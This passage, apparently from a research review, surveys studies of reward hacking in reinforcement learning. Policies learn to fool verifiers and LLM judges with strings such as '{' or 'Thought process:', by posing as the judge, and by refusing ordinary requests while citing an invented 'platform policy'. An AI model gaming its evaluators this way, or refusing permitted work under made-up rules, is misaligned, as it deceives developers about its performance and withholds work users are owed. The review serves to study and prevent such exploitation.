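| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68 | 49 | 12.3 | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 73 | 62 | 18.8 | Yes |
| xVerify-3B | 90 | 78 | 0.4 | No |
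| general-verifier (1.5B) | 90 | 86 | 7.7 | No |

The policy did not learn to fool the two most accurate verifiers, so the experiment does not show that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy was a misleading guide only between the verifiers in the first two rows, which differed by 5 points in precision and 13 in recall. A developer who fine-tunes a verifier makes this same comparison when deciding whether to use the new version.

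The exploited verifier ranked last on the deceptive answers, but the results were less informative about which weaknesses the policy would exploit. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 10.6% of the random strings and the original accepted 20.8%, yet the policy used random strings to fool the fine-tuned one. The original also accepted 23.6% of the lone symbols but showed no sign of being exploited. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit this, but that is hard to accept because the same starting policy learned to write "{" when it trained against the fine-tuned verifier. Chance may have mattered more, if the policy rarely tried such symbols.

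Skill in mathematics did not protect verifiers from deceptive answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B and a version specialised in mathematics had almost the same precision (66% and 67%) and the same recall (54%), but the general model accepted 6.2% of the deceptive answers and the specialised one accepted 23.7%. The specialised version accepted 77.9% of the answers that only claimed to be correct and gave a vague justification. Even at 72 billion parameters, the specialised model accepted 12.0% and the general one 1.2%.

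xVerify-3B is a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict directly instead of reasoning in writing first. In its training run, its average reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, at any of the reported checkpoints up to step 550. Huang and colleagues argue that misleading text can steer written reasoning towards the wrong verdict, and that a verifier without such reasoning offers less to attack. They also suggest that training on a simple choice between correct and incorrect teaches a verifier to ignore irrelevant text.

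These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from two xVerify models, whose resistance may be due to their training data. Giving a verdict without written reasoning is not enough by itself to protect a judge. The judges in Wang's experiments don't write out reasoning either, and policies fooled all of them to some extent, although those judges, unlike xVerify, had no reference answer.

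### How deeply policies fool judges of different skill

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges from four model families. The 12 combinations of policy and judge all used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The judges were "zero-shot", meaning they had no special training for the task.

To compare judges that start with different error rates, the study defines the fooled fraction as

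$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0},$$

where FPR is the judge's current false-positive rate and $\text{FPR}_0$ is its rate before training. It is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as before and 1 if it accepts all of them. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and 47% during steps 101 to 150. Its fooled fraction was therefore (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or 0.37.

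The table lists the seven judges that trained the smaller policy. Its accuracy on new problems was 33% before training.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 (%) | Fooled fraction | Policy accuracy at step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16.1 | 47 | 0.37 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 26.5 | 86 | 0.82 | 25 |
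| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28.2 | 76 | 0.67 | 30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 26.8 | 89 | 0.85 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45.0 | 91 | 0.83 | 11 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43.0 | 99 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 44.9 | 99 | 0.98 | 9 |

Policies tended to fool more accurate judges a smaller fraction of the time. Across all 12 combinations, the Spearman correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). This interval understates the uncertainty because the combinations share judges and policies. Among the seven judges in the table, the correlation was −0.89. AUC may therefore work better for comparing judges of the same policy than for comparing results across policies, although seven judges are too few to be sure.

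AUC was much less useful for telling similar judges apart. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had practically the same AUC, but after a policy trained against each, their fooled fractions were 0.82 and 0.67. Size was no better a guide across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fooled fractions of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo), although within each family the larger judge had a lower fraction than the smaller one.

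The best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, kept policies from losing accuracy but did not improve them much. Under this judge, the smaller policy was as accurate at step 150 as at the start, which means it had replaced wrong answers that the judge rejects with wrong answers that the judge accepts. None of the 12 combinations ever gained more than 4 percentage points in average accuracy on new problems.

The training samples alone would have made the smaller policy's improvement look larger than it was. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the share of correct answers in those samples rose from 24% to 39% within 40 steps, but at step 50 the policy's most probable answers to new problems were hardly any better than before. Training had mostly made its random samples more like its most probable answers, which were more accurate to begin with.

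Flat accuracy could also mean that the training recipe doesn't work. To test this, Wang repeated the training with the gold labels as rewards. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' errors explain that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judges may not have caused its failure to improve under them.

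Wang compared eight candidate measures with AUC and two other baselines on eight combinations and chose the calibration slope, which describes how the probability that an answer is correct changes with the judge's raw score. In absolute value, its correlation with the fooled fraction was 0.95, against 0.76 for AUC. Wang fixed this choice and the fitted formula before training began against three more judges. AUC ranked the three correctly, while the calibration slope reversed one pair. But a random ranking of three judges is right one time in six, so this blind test can't show which measure is better.

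### A judge's lead over the policy

In two pairs of Wang's judge-policy combinations, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled sooner. This is some evidence against the idea that a judge's lead matters more than its accuracy, which would make an average judge safe with a weak enough policy. Wang measured the lead as the difference between the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, both converted to log-odds. In the first pair, Qwen2.5-3B had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and the fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps. Qwen2.5-7B had a lead of 1.49 over the larger policy, and the fooled fraction took about 90 steps to reach 0.5. The second pair was chosen in advance, but the 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the lead from that of the judge.

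The opposite case, where the policy becomes more capable than its judge, is arguably more important, because developers may want to use an existing model to supervise the training of a better one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult contest mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge had no reference answers, and the reward was the share of its eight verdicts that favoured the policy. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

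The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its rewards kept rising. It had learned to add comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. The rate of this behaviour rose to about 90% by 30% of the way through training, and to nearly 100% by 60%. The judge's weights never changed, but its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A test before training would therefore have measured the judge when its assessments were most thorough.

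Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it faster. The judge's weights were unchanged, so differences between model families, which complicate the GSM8K comparison, can't explain the result. This is good evidence that weakening a given judge makes it easier to exploit, but it doesn't show that accuracy predicts which of several unrelated judges is easiest to exploit.

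The training procedure also affects how long a judge stays reliable. In another set of runs, the policy also played a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. With this debate, the same judge kept roughly its initial accuracy for much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the gold labels were the reward. Some of this stability may reflect slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solving problems. The critic's length also had to be limited, because otherwise it won almost every time by being long-winded.

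One comparison in these runs suggests that a judge's starting accuracy matters less than how quickly that accuracy declines. The policy became nearly as accurate with the weakened judge, a critic and a rebuttal as with the normal judge and a critic alone. The weakened judge was less accurate from the start, but its accuracy declined at a similar rate.

### Judges that grade against a rubric

Outside mathematics, developers often give the judge a rubric for each prompt and reward the policy for the requirements it meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and scientific questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one, with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in place of gold labels.

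Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical requirements and 76% of the scientific ones when judging the policy's own answers. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, they took the requirements that the judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated what share of them, weighted by importance, all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly marked 100 equally weighted requirements as met and all three panel members rejected 39 of them, the share would be 39%.

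Under GPT-4o-mini, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Accuracy before training therefore correctly predicted which judge would be fooled more in both fields, but the comparison covers only two judges, with one run for each combination. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise under GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge.

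Even at the first measurement, these rates are far higher than the judges' error rates on the initial test. That test counts every requirement, including many that are easy to judge and whose status never changes. Newly credited requirements are a sample much less favourable to the judges, because they include the cases where the policy has just found wording that the judge accepts. Some may also be random changes of verdict, so the initial 39% may not all be exploitation.

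The judges made the same kinds of mistake throughout. They credited an answer that met only part of a requirement, assumed content that the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the one required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The case of the verifier that accepted "{" was different, because the policy found a kind of answer that looked nothing like an ordinary mistake.

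Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, support the panel's verdict. The policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training.

For developers who can't afford a panel, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that uses only the policy. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four runs, this measure closely followed the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. It can help developers decide when to stop training, but it requires a training run, so they can't use it to choose a judge beforehand.

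### Flaws in the rubric that no judge repairs

Even a perfectly accurate judge rewards the wrong thing if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical policy before and after training under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

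On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and 8.6% on errors and other things it should avoid. A policy can get most of the reward by adding material, and the longer answers contained more false claims.

No human checked these comparisons, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Its direction is more credible than is usual for LLM verdicts, because LLM judges often favour longer answers and here they preferred the shorter ones. The stronger judge also roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine. But a benchmark like RuVerBench, which measures how accurately a judge applies a rubric, can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

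### Reasoning judges and the policies that deceive them

Whether written reasoning makes a judge safer probably depends on the task. When a verifier only had to compare an answer with a reference, written reasoning made it more vulnerable to deceptive answers. For open-ended requests, a judge without written reasoning has to score the answer immediately, with no reference to compare it with.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of judge on general requests. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. They then used GRPO to train three policies, including Llama-3.1-8B, against the smaller judges.

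The table ranks five of the judges by their agreement with the gold judge on 738 existing answers. Agreement is measured as 100 times Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The "distilled" judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning, while the one marked "RL only" learned only from the gold judge's scores.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the policies during training |
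|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Falls after an initial rise |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls after an initial rise |
| 8B, reasoning, RL only | 86.0 | Falls after an initial rise |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Keeps rising |

Agreement barely predicts the outcome here. The judge with the highest agreement failed, while the one with the lowest appeared to succeed. The two lowest-ranked judges had nearly the same agreement, yet their policies had opposite outcomes. Among judges without reasoning, the larger ones took longer to fool and produced policies that were better at their peak.

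The distilled judges' apparent success was misleading. Their policies' gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the Llama policy trained under the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it had stopped answering the prompts. Asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that "platform policy" prohibits writing text. It then added a marker suggesting that its response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy forbidding the request. More than 100 outputs they checked used the same strategy.

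The gold judge gave these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its prompt to warn against them. The outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a system's answers with those of a reference system. In creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. In its answers, this policy made up extra requirements and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark down the other answer for ignoring them.

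The distilled judges had probably learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the gold judge. Reasoning judges therefore resisted exploits that only worked on judges without reasoning, but not more general ones. The experiment would have looked like a success if nobody had read the outputs.

Exploits don't always carry over to other judges. In Wang's tests on Llama-3.2-3B, answers marked wrong that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge had little effect, while those that had fooled the two larger Qwen2.5 judges partly worked. This fits the idea that exploits that fool a stronger judge are more general, although some of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter judge's runs were correct and the checking program had misread them. On the other hand, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped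 so much that the judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. The three models on the panel for the rubric experiments may also make overlapping errors.

### When accuracy helps and when it misleads

Accuracy predicted the outcome best in the GSM8K and rubric experiments. Both compared general-purpose judges not trained for the task, and both measured accuracy on answers the policy gave before training. The measurement therefore covered mistakes the policy was already making, and training went on to reward those same mistakes. In GSM8K, the answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with a faulty step or set-up, much like ordinary errors.

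The verifier that accepted "{" and the judges that accepted invented policies failed on answers that their tests didn't contain. The tests used answers from other models, and even a sample of the policy's own early answers would probably have missed such rare exploits, which turned up in longer searches. Each of Wang's runs produced at most 16,000 answers, while Huang and colleagues' policy had produced about 3.7 million when it began to exploit its verifier at step 450. The correlation of −0.69 may therefore describe only the early part of training, and nobody has tested whether it holds over millions of answers.

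Fine-tuning weakens the link for another reason. General-purpose models that are better at spotting wrong solutions also tend to be more capable in other ways, including at recognising nonsense, so their accuracy partly reflects general ability. Fine-tuning on ordinary right and wrong answers can raise accuracy without improving anything else, so a fine-tuned judge may score as well as a much stronger model but still accept answers that the stronger model would reject. Wang therefore limits the result on AUC to judges without special training.

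The content of the training data probably matters more than whether a judge is fine-tuned. general-verifier and xVerify-3B are both fine-tuned and resisted being fooled during policy training, and Master-RM learned to reject empty replies because its training data included them. Developers can't assume that fine-tuning has made a judge safer because it scores a few points higher on a fixed test, since the fine-tuning data and the test may both lack the answers that a policy will eventually find.

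## Which measurements made before training predict exploitation better?

A policy can exploit a verifier's mistake only if it sometimes produces the kind of answer that the verifier wrongly accepts. The tests described so far measure how often an evaluator accepts bad answers, but not how often a given policy writes them. Lyu and colleagues measured both before training and multiplied them to get what they call a pattern's exposure:

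$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times\text{FPR}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers in each training step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern (its propensity), and FPR is the verifier's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards the policy earns with the pattern in each step when training starts.

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of those answers and that the verifier accepts 61% of the time earns about 6.2 rewards per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.61). A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and that the verifier accepts 90% of the time earns only 2.3. An audit of the verifier alone would rank the second pattern as more dangerous, but the policy initially gets almost three times as much reward from the first.

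### Planting faulty answers in the policy

Lyu and colleagues' policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote answers such as "{" or "Thought process:" unprompted. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers belonged to any of the 14 families they tested, so even a verifier that accepted every answer in those families would have given exposures below 0.03.

They therefore raised the propensities artificially. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of these with faulty strings. They split the families into three groups, and each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on its group. They then made two more versions of the policy, rotating the percentages among the groups so that every family had each percentage once. A string's false-positive rate stays the same across the three versions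 while its propensity changes, which makes it possible to separate their effects.

The researchers measured each string's false-positive rate and used 4,000 of the fine-tuned policy's answers to measure each pattern's propensity. They then trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, with the verifier's verdict as the only reward. They tested four of the seven verifiers with all three versions of the policy on both hard and easy problems, for 24 runs. They used the other three verifiers in nine runs on hard problems and added three control runs using a policy without planted strings, for a total of 36.

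Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. Lyu and colleagues measured the share of outputs that showed a given pattern, were wrong and fooled the verifier. They counted the pattern as exploited once that share had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

### Which pattern the policy exploited first

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how often each measure gave its highest value to the pattern the policy exploited first. The AUC shows how well each measure separated exploited from unexploited patterns in the 24 runs with the first four verifiers.

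| Measure before training | First exploited pattern ranked highest | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |
| Static accuracy | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The comparison with static accuracy is a little unfair, because each verifier has a single accuracy figure for all 14 patterns. But accuracy didn't predict which verifiers were safer either. On hard problems, policies exploited the least accurate of the four verifiers (93.3%) in one of three runs, the middle two (96.7% and 97.9%) in all three runs, and the most accurate (98.5%) in none.

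The false-positive rate has almost as high an AUC as exposure. Verifiers rejected most of the strings nearly every time, and the false-positive rate is enough to identify those as safe. Exposure is better mainly at choosing among the few patterns that a verifier accepts. In five of the 12 runs, the pattern that came first had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

Lyu and colleagues tested this more directly in six further runs. In each, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pair so that one pattern had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher false-positive rate or the higher propensity, and they recorded their predictions before training. The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs, although it had the lower false-positive rate in four and the lower propensity in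 the other two. These runs are arguably better evidence than the 12 main runs, which started from only three versions of the policy.

The results support combining the two factors, but not necessarily by simply multiplying them. On a logarithmic scale, propensity could have had anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.67 times the weight of the false-positive rate, and the predicted pattern would have been the same in all 12 runs.

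Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. The first events in the main runs fit the curve

$$\text{step}\approx\frac{280}{\text{exposure}^{1.03}},$$

so doubling the exposure about halves the wait. For the two patterns in the example above, it gives steps 43 and 119. In later runs, every correctly predicted pattern appeared within the range forecast for it. These ranges were wide, though, such as 44 to 153 for one pattern, and the six runs with two planted patterns all came earlier than the curve's central estimate.

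Lyu and colleagues also retested the two verifiers from Huang and colleagues' surprising result, in which a policy exploited the more accurate one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of the problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%. With planted patterns and hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one. That was the only run with the original verifier in which any pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92, the lowest value at which exploitation occurred in the main runs.

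This confirms the earlier result but isn't evidence that propensity matters. Both verifiers faced the same starting policies, so the whole difference comes from how often they accepted particular strings. For this pair, auditing those strings would have been enough to predict the difference.

### Why hard problems make exploitation more likely

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never spread.

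GRPO offers an explanation, since it gives an accepted answer more weight when few others in its group succeed. If the verifier accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers to a problem, the advantage of each accepted answer is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

In the first ten steps, the vulnerable verifiers accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems, which gives an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted 61% to 67% of answers to easy problems, which gives an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8.

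The formula covers only the accepted answers, but a pattern also loses ground each time the verifier rejects it. Its average advantage is roughly

$$\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

The pattern with a 61% chance of acceptance has an average advantage of 1.03 if the verifier accepts 20% of all answers. If it accepts 65%, the average advantage is −0.08, and training makes the pattern slightly rarer. The pattern's exposure is 6.2 in both cases, so exposure alone would wrongly predict exploitation on the easy problems.

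Multiplying this average advantage by propensity gives a score with an AUC of 0.993. The score also correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all 12 main runs and all six two-pattern runs. Computing it requires only one more measurement, the share of the starting policy's answers that the verifier accepts. Lyu and colleagues treat the score as a secondary analysis. Their hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the gap.

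Two other studies found similar results. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments with planted triggers, the loss of accuracy followed a trigger's average advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. A trigger that the verifier rewarded only half the time had too small an advantage to spread. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) degraded an exact reward in controlled ways and found that the damage depended on the verifier's errors weighted by how much they contributed to the policy's updates.

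### What happens after the first exploit

In six of the runs, the policy later switched from the first pattern it exploited to a second one with a higher false-positive rate.

In one pair of runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the verifier, for example, the policy began to exploit "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" in both. In the initial audit, the verifier accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. Once "{" fills most of a group, the average reward is close to 0.69, so "{" has little advantage left, while "Thought process:" still has one. Exposure therefore matters most at the start. The false-positive rate matters more later, provided the policy still produces the pattern with the higher rate. In another run, such a pattern had disappeared from the outputs before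 it could take over.

Blocking a single pattern did little to delay exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, using a rule to reject one pattern every time, and in three of them exposure correctly predicted which pattern would appear first. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had originally appeared first, another appeared only 10 and 20 steps later than it had. A developer who finds one pattern with high exposure should also check the patterns with the next highest exposure.

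### How far the exposure result reaches

The evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on maths problems with whole-number answers. A larger policy may find patterns outside the 14 families, and exposure can't predict exploitation of a pattern that no one has listed.

The artificial seeding is a bigger limitation, because the policy exploited nothing in the three control runs without it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of reinforcement learning with imperfect verifiers: the policy inherits any exploitation from the starting model, or training amplifies it. The seeded runs fit parts of both, since the starting frequencies largely determined which pattern came first and training then made it far more common. They don't show how a policy first comes to produce such a pattern.

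They also don't show how long a rare pattern takes to spread. Extending the fitted curve to an exposure of 0.03 would put the start of exploitation at about step 10,000. The unseeded policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment learned to write "{" by about step 450. That policy was larger and trained on much bigger batches, so the two step counts aren't directly comparable. But the gap is a good reason not to treat low exposure as proof that a long training run is safe.

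### Training a policy to find a reward model's failures

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for failures without using a predefined list. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy to write answers that the target reward model scores above an ordinary policy's average but a second reward model scores very low.

Suppose the adversarial policy's reward is the target's score minus ten times the second model's score. An answer that scores 1.5 with the target and −2.0 with the second model gets a reward of 21.5. An answer that both models score well, at 2.0 and 1.5, gets −13. The policy therefore learns to write answers on which the two models' scores differ sharply, and most of these answers are bad.

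Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the top reward models on RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial answer higher and human annotators preferred the other one.

| Target reward model | Success of the adversarial policy (%) | Success of an ordinary policy trained for too long (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 24 |
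| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 18 |

High RewardBench scores evidently don't rule out crude failures, which differed from model to model. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to text without punctuation.

The success rates are less useful for choosing a reward model. All three models failed the test badly, and with about 50 human verdicts for each, the difference between 83% and 79% is too small to separate them. The ordinary policy mostly developed minor quirks such as excessive formatting, so the adversarial policy may also find failures that an ordinary one would rarely reach. It searches for a high false-positive rate without accounting for propensity.

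Bukharin and colleagues consider the time until exploitation begins the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness. They used it to test whether the failures they had found were relevant to training. They added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an adversarial answer as the worse one. They then retrained the reward model and searched for new failures. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

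Training the reward model on these failures delayed exploitation. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. The new reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so the benchmark would hardly have predicted the improvement. Two LLM judges and another reward model measured the policies' quality, which leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. In a simulated setting with a gold reward model, the retraining mainly prevented the policy's later decline and raised its best score only slightly.

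Gupta and Joshi describe a study that made a similar repair to an LLM judge by fine-tuning it on short strings that had fooled it. Across ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses previously seen on two datasets. But a new search found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The study covered only one combination of policy and judge, so it's unclear how long the protection would last with others.

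### Using the reward model's own scores to find failures

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that finds answers a reward model misjudges without training an adversary by reinforcement learning. It uses one policy that tends to write good answers and another that tends to write bad ones. As each policy writes, REFORM considers the policy's most likely next words and favours those that the reward model misjudges. This produces good answers with low scores and bad answers with high scores. REFORM labels each answer as good or bad according to which policy wrote it, so no one has to label the answers by hand, but some labels will be wrong.

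The researchers applied this to 5% of the training pairs and added the resulting failures to the data, which increased one training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. The retrained reward models generally lost less accuracy than ordinary ones when the test answers contained extra text, repetition or misspellings, but they did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, a drop of three and nine pairs respectively out of 512 in each test set.

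Policies trained with the new reward model were about as fluent as before and somewhat less harmful. However, Pathmanathan and Huang stopped PPO early and didn't report how quality changed during training, so their results don't show whether REFORM delays exploitation. REFORM's clearest advantage over simpler searches was in finding good answers with low scores. The simpler searches did about as well at finding bad answers with high scores, which a policy has more to gain from.

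### Three levels of pressure on process reward models

A reward model can look robust under a strong attack and still fail in training. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found this with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. The paper used three tests that put increasing pressure on the models.

The first test edits existing solutions and needs no access to the reward model's internals. Rewording a solution or changing its length usually moved the score by less than 0.1, as it should. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question typically lowered the score from a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model by about 0.8, but hardly changed the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Qwen model was better at penalising false assumptions inserted into the reasoning, but it also missed many.

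The second test uses the model's gradients to search for the added text that would most raise the score of a flawed solution. For a smaller Skywork model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the added text raised the average score of flawed solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. For the larger Skywork model, the largest rise on new problems was only 0.07, and for the Qwen model the search failed completely.

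In the third test, Tiwari and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter policies on contest problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. The policies scored above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. Those trained with the Skywork reward model learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. Those trained with the Qwen model, which had resisted the gradient search, wrote very little, so there was nothing for the reward model to mark as wrong.

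How the Qwen model scores solutions probably explains both results. A solution gets the score of its worst step, so adding text to a flawed solution can't easily raise its score. The gradient search couldn't remove the flawed steps, but a policy can omit them. An attack that can change only part of the answer may be weaker than training, even with full access to a model's internals.

Gupta and Joshi report that rewording a policy's answers removed 43% of its gain in reward, even though rewording existing solutions had hardly affected their scores. The test on existing solutions therefore missed a weakness that showed up only in the trained policy's answers. The policy's low accuracy is less informative, since the problems were very hard for such a small policy and left it few correct answers to learn from.

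### When exploitation begins

A developer who can't remove every flaw may want to know how long training will stay safe. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by adding known biases to an LLM judge. The judge added 0.5 to the score of any answer with a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They used the score without this bonus as the measure of true quality.

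Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts with each of four biases, for eight runs in total. In six runs, the policy started exploiting the bias between step 68 and step 478. In the other two, it never did. The bonus was the same size in every run, so it can't explain why the starting points differed. They suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the policy hardly ever produced the rewarded feature, which would mean a low propensity.

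For the other six, the study compared how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, using an odds ratio that is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers. The two biases with the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, took 478 and 460 steps. The three with the highest, 0.91 to 1.09, took between 68 and 116 steps. A feature that often appears in good answers probably spreads along with them even before the policy benefits much from the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this, and the ratio isn't strictly measured before training, since it comes from the first 60 steps. A sample from the starting policy might serve the same purpose, but the study didn't test that.

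The policy's abilities affected how quickly it exploited a bias after finding it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required words every time but a rigid output format only 66% of the time. The format bias also spread unusually slowly during training.

The same flaw can also lead to very different results under different training settings. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 coding experiments in which policies could earn full reward without solving the problem, for example by fitting the program to the visible test cases. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the answers were exploits. A policy that exploited the flaw more often before training sometimes reached onset later than one that had rarely exploited it. Onset also varied with the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt, the order of the prompts, and chance.

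This is consistent with the results on exposure. Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within a run, where the training settings are the same, while Deng and colleagues compared whole runs with different policies and settings. Exposure can show which flaw is likely to be exploited first, even if it doesn't predict when that will happen under every training recipe.

To predict when exploitation will begin, Deng and colleagues built a simulator called SimHack. For each prompt, it tracks the probability that an answer will be correct, an exploit or neither. At each simulated step, it samples answers, calculates how GRPO would reward them, and adjusts the probabilities for all prompts, using effects learned from real training runs. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range of likely onset times.

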